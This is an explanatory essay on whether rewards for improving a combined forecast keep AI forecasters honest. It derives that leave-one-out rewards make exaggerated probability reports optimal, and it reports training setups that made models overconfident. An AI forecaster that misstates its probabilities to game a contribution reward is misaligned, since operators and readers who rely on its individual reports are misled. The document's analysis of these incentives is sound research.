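# Do rewards for improving a group forecast keep AI forecasters honest?

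## What is an honest forecast, and what is a contribution reward?

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for a bill passing before June. Governments and companies have long collected such forecasts from people, and many now also collect them from large language models, which take in background material on a question and return a probability. Forecasters tend to make different mistakes, so the operator of a forecasting system often combines several forecasts into one. The operator then has to decide whether to reward each forecaster for the accuracy of its own forecast or for how much that forecast improves the combined one. When the forecaster is a language model, developers use the reward in training, adjusting the model so that outputs with a higher reward become more likely.

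The most accurate forecaster in a group can differ from the one that contributes most to the group's forecast. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, searched for the best team of five forecasts from a pool of AI models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model in the pool, yet leaving it out worsened the team's forecast more than leaving out any other model. An operator might reasonably want to reward that contribution. But the forecast that earns the most under such a reward may differ from what the forecaster believes.

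A forecaster's *belief* is the probability it assigns to an event given all its information, and its *report* is the probability it states. A forecast is honest when the two are equal. An honest forecast can still turn out badly, since a forecaster may have good evidence for a belief of 0.9 and the event may still not happen. The *aggregate* is the single forecast made by combining several reports. The simplest aggregate is the plain average, which gives every report equal weight.

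### How a score can favour the truth

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability 0.6. If it reports 0.6, it scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, so its expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it reports 1.0, it scores 0 if the event happens and 1 if it does not, so its expected score rises to 0.40.

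The same holds for any belief. Write p for the belief and r for the report. The expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero exactly when r = p. The second term is the loss that even an honest forecaster expects, because the event is uncertain.

A *strictly proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best only when the report equals the belief. The Brier score is one, and the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is another. Some natural-looking scores are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome, instead of the squared difference, the forecaster with belief 0.6 would do best to report 1.0, with an expected loss of 0.40 compared with 0.48 for reporting 0.6.

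An *accuracy reward* depends on the strictly proper score of the forecaster's own report. Developers already train models with such rewards. *Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe published by Thinking Machines, uses a Brier reward (higher is better) on 1,024 questions from prediction markets. On later questions not used in training, the average reward rose from 0.800 to 0.829 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 0.795 to 0.848 for GLM-5.3. Always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.750.

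The proof assumes that the forecaster cares only about its average reward. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75 and whose pay is 100 times one minus the Brier score. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 0.5 pays 75 for certain, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 0.5. Standard reinforcement learning aims to maximize the average reward, so risk aversion matters more for people than for models, although a training algorithm can break the assumption in a different way, as a case below shows.

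### Rewards for contribution

A *contribution reward* depends on how much a report improves the aggregate. Let S be a strictly proper score written so that higher is better, for instance one minus the Brier score. The *leave-one-out reward* of forecaster i is then

u_i = S(aggregate with i) − S(aggregate without i).

If three forecasters report 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the aggregate is a plain average, it is 0.60 with the third forecaster and 0.55 without. If the event happens, these aggregates score 0.8400 and 0.7975, so the third forecaster earns the difference, 0.0425. If it does not happen, they score 0.6400 and 0.6975, so the third forecaster loses 0.0575.

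Forecaster i's report does not affect the subtracted term, so it can change the forecaster's reward only through the first term, where the proper score grades the aggregate. The proof above showed that a forecaster should want the *graded* number to equal its belief. It does not show that the forecaster should report its belief when the report is only one input to that number.

Contribution rewards are older than AI forecasting. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes a "Wonderful Life" reward for systems of many learning agents, in which each agent receives the group's reward minus the reward the group would have had if that agent's behaviour were held at a fixed setting. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) explains that such difference rewards are attractive because any action that raises an agent's difference reward also raises the group's reward. This guarantee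 is useful, but it concerns only the group's result. An agent can satisfy it fully by picking whichever report most helps the group's forecast, even if that report doesn't match the agent's belief.

Leave-one-out rewards can give nothing to forecasters who duplicate each other, even when they improve the group forecast. Suppose two forecasters both report 0.8, the event happens, and the operator would have used 0.5 without any forecasters. Removing either one leaves the average at 0.8, so each earns nothing, although together they raised the score from 0.75 to 0.96. The *Shapley reward*, from cooperative game theory, instead averages a forecaster's marginal contribution over all orders in which the group could have assembled. Whichever of the two arrives first adds 0.21 and the other adds nothing, so each earns 0.105. *Compositional RL* (2026) compared the two measures in a pool of four language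 models, where an exact Shapley calculation needs only 16 groupings. The measures tracked each other, but leave-one-out was lower in nearly every case because the remaining models made up for the one removed.

Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, used both approaches to measure how much individual models added to combined forecasts of US deaths from COVID-19. Measuring contributions afterwards raises a question of honesty only when a forecaster's pay or training depends on the result. The question also arises, in a different form, under a *market scoring rule*, where forecasters report one after another and each receives the change in score from the previous report to its own.

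### Honest whatever the others do, or only if they are honest

A reward is *incentive compatible* if reporting one's belief is a best choice. In the strong version, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the other forecasters report. In the weak version, there is a *truthful equilibrium*, meaning honesty is each forecaster's best choice if the others are honest, but may not be if they aren't. An ordinary accuracy reward makes honesty a dominant strategy because the formula doesn't include anyone else's report. The formula for a contribution reward does include the other reports, so whether honesty is still best depends on its details.

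Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, show a safe way and an unsafe way to do this. The safe way is to reward a forecaster with its own proper score minus the average score of the others. The forecaster cannot affect the subtracted part, so honesty remains the dominant strategy. A leave-one-out reward also subtracts something the forecaster cannot affect, so it looks safe for the same reason, but the remaining term is the aggregate's score instead of the forecaster's own.

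In their unsafe case, the other forecasters' reports *multiply* the score. Four forecasters start from even odds and compete for a prize. One sees a signal that is right 80% of the time, and the other three see signals that are right 70% of the time. The weight on the first forecaster's score grows with the probabilities that the others report. Those probabilities tend to be higher when the event is going to happen, so the average weight is 0.60 if it happens and about 0.45 if it does not. If the first forecaster's signal points to the event, its belief is 0.8. But its score is weighted more heavily if the event happens, so its best report is 0.843. This is an *exaggeration*, which means a report that is further than the forecaster's belief from what it expects the others to say.

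The other three forecasters are honest throughout this example, so it rules out even an equilibrium in which everyone is honest. Some earlier work treats the other reports as fixed numbers, which makes the multiplier constant and honesty look optimal. Other forecasters are consulted because they know something about the outcome, and the problem appears only when the analysis allows for this.

### What "honest" can mean for a trained model

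Describing a forecaster as choosing its best report fits a person weighing up a payment scheme, but less obviously fits a language model. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief with the intent that the listener accept it. It distinguishes honesty, which is a match between statement and belief, from accuracy, which is a match between belief and fact. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) argues that honesty applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons, and uses the term "reliability" for systems that are purely tools.

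The incentive question depends only on whether the probability a model states differs from the best estimate it could give from its information. Training can cause such a difference without any intention to deceive. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, for example, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a very small model to predict yes-or-no answers in 20 categories, each with its own true probability of "yes". The reward was the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. The model learned to report 0.01 or 0.99, the most extreme probabilities available, in every category. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239. Without the division by the spread,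 the error was 0.002.

This happens because, once the model's reports cluster above one half, its rewards vary more when the answer is "no" than when it is "yes". Dividing by the larger spread shrinks the penalties that should limit overconfidence. The model in this experiment was little more than a table of adjustable numbers, so it could not have intended to mislead anyone. The same division also made a language model overconfident when it predicted the results of gene experiments. Its calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

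The choice of reward can do similar damage by itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that rewarding only right answers gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and so encourages confident guessing. When they added a Brier term for the model's stated confidence, calibration error on a set of factual questions fell from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy stayed about the same (63.0% against 62.1%). For a trained model, then, the "best report" of the theory becomes the report that training reinforces. Which report that is depends on the whole training procedure, since starting from a proper score did not prevent the damage in the GRPO case.

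Training may also change the belief along with the report. Owain Evans and colleagues raised this possibility in 2021, arguing that a system that must state only what it believes has an incentive to believe whatever is useful to state. Such a system would pass a test of honesty and still give poor forecasts. How far anyone can measure a model's belief separately from its report is another question, though *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) finds that the notion of belief predicts the behaviour of the most capable models well.

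### Finding things out and reporting them

The discussion so far has taken the forecaster's information as given, but in practice a reward also affects how much the forecaster finds out. Liu and Saona's model treats gathering information and reporting as separate steps. The operator first announces the reward. The forecaster then decides whether to pay for information, and then what to report. Finally, the outcome becomes known and the operator pays the reward.

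A reward can lead a forecaster to report its belief honestly without giving it enough reason to do the research that would improve that belief. Suppose an event has even odds, and research would move the forecaster's belief to 0.8 or 0.2, each equally likely. The research would lower its expected Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.16. If the forecaster earns 100 times one minus the Brier score, the research is worth 9 to it. If the research costs 10, the forecaster will skip it and honestly report 0.5. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025) acknowledges a similar weakness in its own forecast market, where the sellers' scores were so close that their rewards barely differed, leaving them little reason to improve.

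The reward that best motivates research can give forecasters little reason to report their exact probability. Liu and Saona look for the reward that gives the strongest incentive to do research when payments are capped. For yes-or-no events, they find an optimal rule that pays according to which side of the starting probability the report falls on. If the starting probability is 0.5, reports of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 all earn the same. Telling the truth is still a best choice under this rule, but not the only one. However, *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds settings in which the ordinary Brier and logarithmic rules are the best at motivating research.

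For a language model, the information step includes which documents it retrieves and which lines of reasoning it follows. An operator who rewards contribution usually hopes to change this step, so that a model looks for evidence the others have missed. But the same reward also applies when the model states its probability. If one forecaster reports 0.9 and all the others report 0.5, the aggregate receives the same numbers whether that forecaster found something new and believes 0.9, or believes 0.7 and is exaggerating.

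## Why pay a forecaster for contribution rather than accuracy?

The average of several forecasts can be more accurate than the typical individual forecast, and the size of the gain depends on how much the forecasters disagree. An accuracy reward pays a forecaster the same whether its report adds something to the others or repeats them. A contribution reward is meant to pay for what the report adds.

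### Disagreement and the error of an average

Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published the central result in 1994, in work on neural networks. Write y for the outcome (1 or 0), r_i for the report of forecaster i, and r̄ for the plain average of the reports. Each forecaster's error is the sum of its distance from the average and the average's own error:

r_i − y = (r_i − r̄) + (r̄ − y).

Squaring both sides gives

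(r_i − y)² = (r_i − r̄)² + 2(r_i − r̄)(r̄ − y) + (r̄ − y)².

Now take the mean over all forecasters. The middle term disappears, because the distances of the reports from their own average add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

(r̄ − y)² = mean of (r_i − y)² − mean of (r_i − r̄)².

The left side is the group's Brier score. The first term on the right is the average Brier score of its members, and the second, usually called diversity, measures how spread out their reports are. So the group's error equals the average member's error minus diversity.

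Suppose two forecasters report 0.5 and 0.9 and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.01, or 0.13 on average. Each report is 0.2 away from the average of 0.7, so diversity is 0.2² = 0.04. The group's error is 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09, the same as the Brier score for a forecast of 0.7.

Diversity can't be negative, so a plain average never scores worse than its members do on average, but it can score worse than its best member, as it does here. Diversity alone doesn't reduce the group's error, because spreading reports out around the same average raises diversity and the members' average error by equal amounts. Two forecasters who both reported 0.7 would have had the same group error of 0.09, with no diversity and an average error of 0.09.

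Disagreement helps when forecasters make their worst mistakes on different questions, so that the average is seldom far wrong. A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Suppose an operator has four forecasters and is thinking of adding a fifth to the plain average. Let E be the expected Brier score of the existing average and V that of the new forecaster. Let C be the expected product of their two errors, which is large when both tend to be badly wrong on the same questions. The new average gives the old one a weight of 4/5 and the newcomer a weight of 1/5, so its expected Brier score is

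(16E + 8C + V) / 25.

The newcomer improves the group if 8C + V is less than 9E, so the error it shares with the group counts eight times as much as its own error.

Suppose the group's expected error, E, is 0.16 and there are two candidates. The first is nearly as accurate as the group, with V = 0.17, but makes much the same mistakes, with C = 0.158. The second is clearly less accurate, with V = 0.20, but makes different mistakes, with C = 0.14. The first would lower the group's expected error by 0.00024 and the second by 0.0048, twenty times as much. An accuracy reward would still be larger for the first candidate. The leave-one-out reward would, on average, equal the improvement each candidate brings.

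### Teams of AI forecasters

Aitchison and colleagues tested this idea on current kinds of models in the study that found Grok 4 so hard to replace. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, all resolved between May and July 2025. The pool contained Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Mantic had trained for forecasting. Each team had five forecasts, with at most three from any one model, which allows 101 different teams. The researchers scored every team on a logarithmic scale where a constant answer of 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100.

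The best team combined two forecasts from the trained model with one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The best team without Grok 4 scored about 1.7 points worse, and the best team without the trained model scored about 0.6 points worse. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made a difference of less than 0.1 points. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave probabilities close to Gemini 3 Pro's, so any of the three could largely replace the others, while Grok 4 and the trained model disagreed with those three more often. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the trained model gained about 2.7.

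The study's ranking looks fragile, although its authors treat it as robust and only the exact sizes of the gaps as indicative. They give no confidence intervals, and a gap of 1.7 points per question comes to about 190 points over 113 questions. Doubling the probability given to what happened earns 100 points, so two questions on which Grok 4 doubled the team's probability would account for the whole gap. The researchers also chose the best team and scored it on the same questions, which inflates its score. The five models were within a few points of each other when working alone, so the study can't show how much accuracy is worth giving up for diversity.

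Results from Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament suggest that an extra forecaster often adds little to a group's forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The team of the top ten bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a gap well within the range of chance. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them. On a yes-or-no question, a team falls 12 points behind if it gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.62 and the professionals give it 0.70. Every bot team with 30 or more members did worse than the top ten.

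Metaculus combines a team's yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, so the identity above doesn't apply exactly, but the weaker bots probably still added more error than their disagreement could offset. This is a reason to prefer a contribution reward to a simple bonus for being different, which would have rewarded many of those bots. A leave-one-out reward penalizes a forecaster that makes the group worse. But the result also supports rewarding accuracy, since picking bots by their individual results was enough to assemble a team about as good as the professionals.

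An operator who chooses the models can look for a varied team directly, as Aitchison and colleagues did, without rewarding any model for its contribution. The argument for contribution rewards is stronger when the forecasters decide what to look into. Variety then depends on the reward, and there are good reasons to expect accuracy rewards to encourage little of it.

### How pay for being right narrows attention

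*Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012) gives an example in which a group votes on whether an event will happen. There are four signals, each equally likely to point to yes or no. The event happens if the first signal and at least one other point to yes, or if the other three all do. Each person has time to watch only one signal and votes the way it points. Those who watch the first signal will be right 7/8 of the time, compared with 5/8 for those who watch any of the others.

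If the operator pays a fixed sum for each correct vote, everyone ends up watching the first signal, and the group is right 87.5% of the time. If 40% of the people watch the first signal and 20% watch each of the other three, the average person is right only 72.5% of the time, but the majority is always right. This is because the votes combine in the same way as the rule that decides the event. The people watching the first signal need the support of only one other signal's watchers to reach 60%, and the watchers of the other three signals reach 60% together.

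Hong and colleagues compare the fixed payment with one modelled on betting markets, where everyone who votes correctly shares a fixed pot. A correct vote then pays more when fewer people are correct, which draws some people to the neglected signals, but too few. People stop switching when about 72% of them watch the first signal and about 9% watch each of the others. Because a majority still watches the first signal, the group is right 87.5% of the time, the same as under the fixed payment. The first signal is right so often that watching it still pays more on average even when far more people watch it than the group needs.

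The shared pot did better in most of their simulations. In one, 101 simulated people learned over 30,000 rounds to predict an event that depended on five equally important signals. The majority was right 87.4% of the time with fixed payments and 96.4% with a shared pot. When people could also copy others who had earned more, these figures fell to 84.8% and 95.4%, because copying reduces variety. In a harder version with nine signals of random importance, the researchers ranked the four combinations of payment and learning by group accuracy and then by individual accuracy. The second ranking was the exact reverse of the first, so an operator who chose the combination with the most accurate individuals would have got the worst group forecast.

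The advantage of the shared pot shrank when one signal changed the meaning of another. A stronger version divided each payment by the square of the number of correct voters, to favour lone successes even more, but this raised group accuracy only a little above the ordinary pot's.

Experiments with people also suggest that personal rewards can reduce variety. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (Bazazi et al., 2019) reports this effect for collective judgments in an interactive setting. The decomposition suggests one way it can happen. If the forecasters who report 0.5 and 0.9 see each other's answers and both move to 0.7, their average error falls from 0.13 to 0.09 when the event happens, which improves their average score, but the group's error stays at 0.09. Real groups can do worse, because people who copy the first speaker pull the average towards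 that person's mistakes.

### Paying those who are right when the group is wrong

*Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2016) proposes a more drastic payment, the "minority reward", which pays people only for correct votes shared by fewer than half of the voters. The paper's model resembles the four-signal example, but with up to 10,000 signals of varying importance. Each signal is +1 or −1, and the outcome is the sign of their weighted sum. Each simulated person sees one signal and votes according to its sign, and people gradually copy those who earn more.

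In the four-signal example, this payment works, unlike the shared pot. As long as most people watch the first signal, the majority is wrong whenever the other three signals all point the other way. Everyone watching those three signals then collects a reward, and nobody watching the first signal ever does. People keep leaving the first signal until fewer than half are watching it. The majority is then always right, and nobody has a reason to move.

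The simulations compared this payment with the fixed sum and the shared pot, and also with simply spreading people evenly over all signals. With 10,000 signals, the differences were large:

| Payment | Signals that people end up watching | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum for each correct vote | Almost everyone watches the most important one | Barely more than half the time |
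| Pot shared by all correct voters | Only the most important 10% | About 65% |
| None (people spread evenly) | All, equally | About 80% |
| Minority reward | All, in proportion to importance | Close to 100% |

Under the fixed sum, the group does little better than a coin toss because even the most important of 10,000 signals barely predicts the outcome by itself. The shared pot does worse than no incentive because it leads people to neglect nine signals in ten that would have been useful together. Mann and Helbing conclude that rewards should go mainly to "those who tell us something we don't already know".

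The near-perfect result depends on the signals being independent of each other and the population being large compared with the number of signals. An operator combining five language models is in a very different position, because each model takes in many pieces of evidence at once and five models are too few to cover thousands of signals in proportion. Payments also shrink as the group improves. When the majority is always right, nobody is in a correct minority, so nobody earns anything. The simulation avoids this by rescaling payments so that the average person always receives the same amount. A real operator would have to do something similar, or forecasters would have less reason to keep working as the group improved.

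### Feedback rewards and layered votes

The minority reward treats every correct dissenter alike. *Individual incentives that promote collective intelligence* (Guocheng Wang, Joshua Plotkin and two co-authors, 2025) proposes a payment that also depends on how strongly each person expressed an opinion. *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (Wang, Su and Plotkin, 2026) compares this payment with an accuracy reward and adds a third payment for groups that vote in several stages.

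Let Y be the outcome, Y_A the opinion of person A, and Ŷ the group's prediction. The accuracy reward is −(Y_A − Y)², a squared error like the Brier score. People who copy better-paid neighbours under this reward all end up watching the single most predictive signal. The "feedback" reward is

Y_A(Y − Ŷ),

which multiplies a person's opinion by the group's error. When the group's prediction is too low, people with higher opinions earn more, and when it is too high, people with lower opinions do.

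The formula measures a kind of contribution. Suppose the group's prediction is a number, and slightly more people adopt A's opinion, shifting the prediction by a small amount εY_A. The group's squared error, (Y − Ŷ)², then falls by about 2εY_A(Y − Ŷ), which is the feedback reward multiplied by a constant. People who copy high earners therefore copy the opinions that would have helped the group most, but the formula can also favour overstating an opinion.

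When the outcome and the group's prediction can each only be +1 or −1, the feedback reward is zero if the group is right. If the group is wrong, a person whose opinion was +1 or −1 gains 2 if they were right and loses 2 if they were wrong. This is close to the minority reward, with an added penalty for people who shared the group's mistake.

Wang and colleagues prove that feedback works when the outcome depends on a weighted sum of the signals. Let φ be the sum of all opinions, so that the group's prediction is the sign of φ. The proof follows the quantity

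V = E[(Ŷ − Y)φ],

where E stands for the average over many rounds. V is zero if the group is always right, and larger if it is often wrong by a wide margin. As people copy those who earn more, V falls at a rate equal to the variance of average earnings across the population. It therefore keeps falling until everyone earns the same. In simulations with up to 100 signals, the group became almost perfectly accurate.

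A simple vote can't answer some questions, however forecasters are rewarded, because of the way it combines their opinions. Suppose an event happens when two signals agree and doesn't happen when they disagree. Neither signal is informative alone, and no weighted sum of the two captures this rule. In simulations of such problems, a single vote with feedback rewards did no better than chance.

The third payment, "marginal feedback", is for groups that vote in stages, such as districts that elect representatives who then vote on a law. It pays the feedback reward only to people whose own group's verdict could change if their opinion were removed or counted twice. If the members of a five-person group hold opinions of +1 or −1 and split three to two, all five qualify. If they split four to one, nobody does. Marginal feedback is similar to the leave-one-out reward because both depend on how removing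 one person's opinion would affect the group's result.

In simulations of about 10,000 people in 101 groups, marginal feedback led to accuracies of 92% to 97% on four problems with two signals each. Ordinary feedback with the same two stages of voting did no better than chance on the problems that a single vote can't solve, because it rewarded and penalized people whose groups had no influence on the result. Harder problems needed more stages. On one with six signals, the best accuracy was 57% with two stages, 87% with three and 90% with four. With more stages, a person earned a reward only if their opinion could have changed the verdict at every stage between them and the final one. Adding stages therefore meant that fewer people earned a reward in each round, and the population took longer to learn.

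An operator of AI forecasters may face a milder form of the same problem. Rewarding only the reports that changed the result identifies contributions more precisely, but it usually leaves most forecasters with nothing to learn from.

### What these models assume about honesty

All these results concern which signals people watch, and the models are mostly built on the assumption that people then report what they have seen. Hong and colleagues state that they assume people have incentives to reveal their predictions, and they acknowledge that the incentive problems they set aside are real.

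The paper's own simulation shows how much that assumption can hide. Each simulated person records which prediction has earned the most for each pattern of signals, and makes that prediction the next time. With a shared pot, the paper notes, the prediction that has earned the most may be the less likely outcome. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 60% chance, and expects 80% of the others to predict it whether or not it happens. If the payment is one divided by the share of people who were right, predicting the event earns 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 on average. Predicting that it won't happen earns 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, so the person does better by voting against their own belief.

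Mann and Helbing's simulated people can't do this, because the model makes them vote the way their signal points. Without that rule, the minority reward would tempt them even more strongly. Someone who is 90% sure of an event, and certain that most others will vote for it, can never earn anything by agreeing. Voting against it earns a reward in the 10% of cases where the event doesn't happen. If many people reasoned this way, the operator could no longer infer from the votes what anyone had observed, and the near-perfect accuracy would be lost.

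A taste for disagreement can also affect how much people find out. *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (2025) studies people who choose between two actions one after another, prefer the less popular one, and decide how much private information to acquire before choosing. Once the consensus is informative enough, people have little reason to investigate further, but a preference for the less popular action can restore that reason. The preference can also make people disagree without having learned anything new. The paper derives the exact condition under which it keeps people learning until their beliefs are correct.

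In Wang and colleagues' model, people can change both which signal they observe and what they report. Each person's opinion is the signal multiplied by a personal number, which the paper describes as the strength of the connection that the person believes in. But people copy both the choice of signal and the number from others who receive higher rewards, so the reward directly shapes the supposed belief. The model contains no separate belief to compare with the stated opinion, so it can't be used to tell whether a person has learned that a signal is important or that exaggerating it brings a higher reward.

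## What should a forecaster report when it is paid for improving an average?

Suppose a forecaster has finished its research and believes that an event has probability p. The operator takes the plain average of n reports and pays each forecaster the leave-one-out reward, based on the Brier score. Because the forecaster's information is fixed, any difference between its best report and p comes from the reward alone.

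### The best report

Write r for the forecaster's report and A for the average of the other n − 1 reports. The group forecast is

q = (r + (n − 1)A) / n.

The group's score without the forecaster doesn't depend on r, so the forecaster earns most by minimizing the expected value of (q − y)², where y is the outcome, 1 or 0. It usually has to report without knowing A. Let m be the value it expects A to have, given all its information. Raising r by a small amount raises q by 1/n of that amount, so the expected loss changes at the rate

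(2/n) × [(r + (n − 1)m)/n − p].

The loss is lowest where this rate is zero, which gives the best report:

r* = np − (n − 1)m.

If the formula gives a number above 1, the best report is 1, because the loss keeps falling as the report rises to 1. If it gives a number below 0, the best report is 0.

With five forecasters, p = 0.6 and m = 0.5, the formula gives 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0, so a forecaster who thinks the event is slightly more likely than not should report that it is certain. An honest report of 0.6 would bring the average to 0.52, but a report of 1.0 would bring it to 0.60, the forecaster's belief. If the others' average is exactly 0.5, the expected reward is 0.0036 for the honest report and 0.0100 for the exaggerated one.

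Equivalently, r* − m = n(p − m). If a forecaster has one fifth of the weight, its best report is five times as far from the others' average as its belief is, unless that would put the report below 0 or above 1. The best report is therefore 0 or 1 for all but a narrow range of beliefs. With m = 0.5, that range is 0.4 to 0.6 for five forecasters and 0.45 to 0.55 for ten.

Under the Brier score, only the expected average of the others' reports, m, affects the choice of r. The formula therefore holds even if the forecaster is very unsure what the others will report and their reports are closely related to the outcome. Under other strictly proper scores, the uncertainty can matter. But if the forecaster knows the others' reports exactly, every strictly proper score leads to the same formula, since each gives the best expected score when the group forecast equals p.

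Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* for a more general game, in which each player wants a weighted average to land on a private target. A player with weight w exaggerates by a factor of 1/w, so the players with the least influence exaggerate most. In forecasting, the target is the forecaster's belief. The targets in their game are independent, but forecasters who study the same event tend to have related beliefs. Evidence that raises a forecaster's p usually also raises the m it expects, which reduces the exaggeration.

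### Honesty requires agreement

This effect is strong enough to make honesty a best choice only if p = m for every forecaster, whatever each of them has learned. That is possible only in a group whose members never disagree.

Suppose the forecasters share the same prior, meaning they would all assign the same probabilities before receiving any private information, and suppose no belief is ever exactly 0 or 1. Write p_i for the belief of forecaster i. If everyone else is honest, m is the average belief that i expects the others to have. Honesty is a best choice for i only if np_i − (n − 1)m = p_i, which simplifies to p_i = m. So honesty is an equilibrium only if, for every forecaster,

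p_i = the average of the other beliefs that i expects, given its information.

Multiply both sides by p_i and take the expectation over everything the forecasters might learn:

E[p_i²] = (1/(n − 1)) × the sum of E[p_i p_j] over all other forecasters j.

Summing these equations over all n forecasters makes the left side the sum of all the E[p_i²]. On the right side, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each E[p_i p_j] is at most √(E[p_i²] E[p_j²]), which is at most (E[p_i²] + E[p_j²])/2. Replacing every E[p_i p_j] with this last bound would make the right side equal to the left. The two sides can therefore be equal only if every E[p_i p_j] reaches its bound, which requires p_i and p_j to always be the same. Conversely, if all beliefs are always the same, then p_i = m and honesty is an equilibrium.

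With a plain average, then, honesty is an equilibrium only in groups whose members duplicate each other, where the leave-one-out reward never pays anything.

The theorem has to exclude beliefs of 0 and 1 because a forecaster at the end of the scale has no room to exaggerate. Suppose one of two forecasters always knows the outcome and the other always believes 0.5. The first would like to report 1.5 or −0.5 to pull the average to the truth, but the closest it can get is its honest belief of 1 or 0. The second expects the first to report 0.5 on average, so its best report is also its honest belief. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium even though the two always disagree.

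*When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) states that paying forecasters for their marginal contribution makes honest reporting a dominant strategy, but the formula above shows that it does not for a plain average.

### Misreporting can improve the forecast

This need not make the group forecast worse, as an example with an unlimited scale shows. Five forecasters estimate a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and variance 1. Each sees a private signal s, which is the quantity plus independent normal noise, also with variance 1. Half the variance of a signal comes from the quantity and half from noise, so a forecaster's best estimate, and its honest report, is 0.5s.

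Suppose now that the other four each report a times their own signal. A forecaster who has seen s expects each of the other signals to be 0.5s, so it expects their average report to be 0.5as. Its best report is

5 × 0.5s − 4 × 0.5as = (2.5 − 2a)s.

If the others report honestly, a = 0.5 and the forecaster's best report is 1.5s, three times its own estimate. In equilibrium everyone uses the same multiple, so a = 2.5 − 2a, which gives a = 5/6, or about 0.833.

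The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true quantity, for several ways of reporting.

| Reports | Error of the group's average | Error of a single report |
|---|---|---|
| All honest (0.5s) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| One at 1.5s, four honest | 0.22 | 2.50 for the one at 1.5s, 0.50 for the others |
| All at 1.5s | 0.70 | 2.50 |
| Equilibrium (all at 0.833s) | 0.167 | 0.72 |

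In equilibrium, the group's error is 0.167, little more than half of what honest reports would give, although each individual report is worse. This is the lowest error that anyone could reach with all five signals. The best estimate from five signals is their sum divided by six, which is 0.833 times their average. Honest reports average to only 0.5 times the average signal, because each forecaster halves its signal to allow for the weak evidence that one noisy signal provides. Five signals together are much stronger evidence, and taking a plain average of the reports does not adjust for this.

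Misreporting here compensates for a poor aggregation rule. An operator who knew the numbers could get the same group forecast by collecting honest reports and multiplying their average by 5/3.

The exaggeration also raises the diversity of the reports, as measured by the previous decomposition, from 0.20 to 0.56, even though no forecaster has learned anything new. An operator therefore can't infer from the greater spread that the forecasters are doing more independent research.

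The group's gain depends on everyone exaggerating by a suitable amount. Reporting 1.5s is the best choice for one forecaster if the other four are honest, but if all five do it, the group's error more than doubles. So the result depends on how the forecasters learn. If they all start out honest and then repeatedly update at the same time, each choosing the best reply to the others' last reports, they go from 0.5s to 1.5s, then to −0.5s, then to 3.5s, with ever larger swings. If they take turns, they settle at 0.833s. Li and colleagues describe a similar turn-taking process for their game, in which players need to see each other's latest reports but don't need to know each other's targets.

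### Why equilibrium reports never hurt the group

The improvement in this example follows from a general property of the leave-one-out reward, which gives every forecaster the same goal of minimizing the group's expected loss. That loss is a smooth convex function of all the reporting rules taken together, so if no forecaster can lower it alone, they can't lower it by changing their rules together either. Every equilibrium therefore gives the most accurate group forecast that a plain average can produce from the forecasters' information, which is at least as accurate as the one honest reporting gives.

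This argument holds only if forecasters share a prior, care only about the reward and have reached an equilibrium. It also applies only to the group forecast. Someone who reads an individual report may be worse off, especially on a probability scale, where a forecaster can't go below 0 or above 1.

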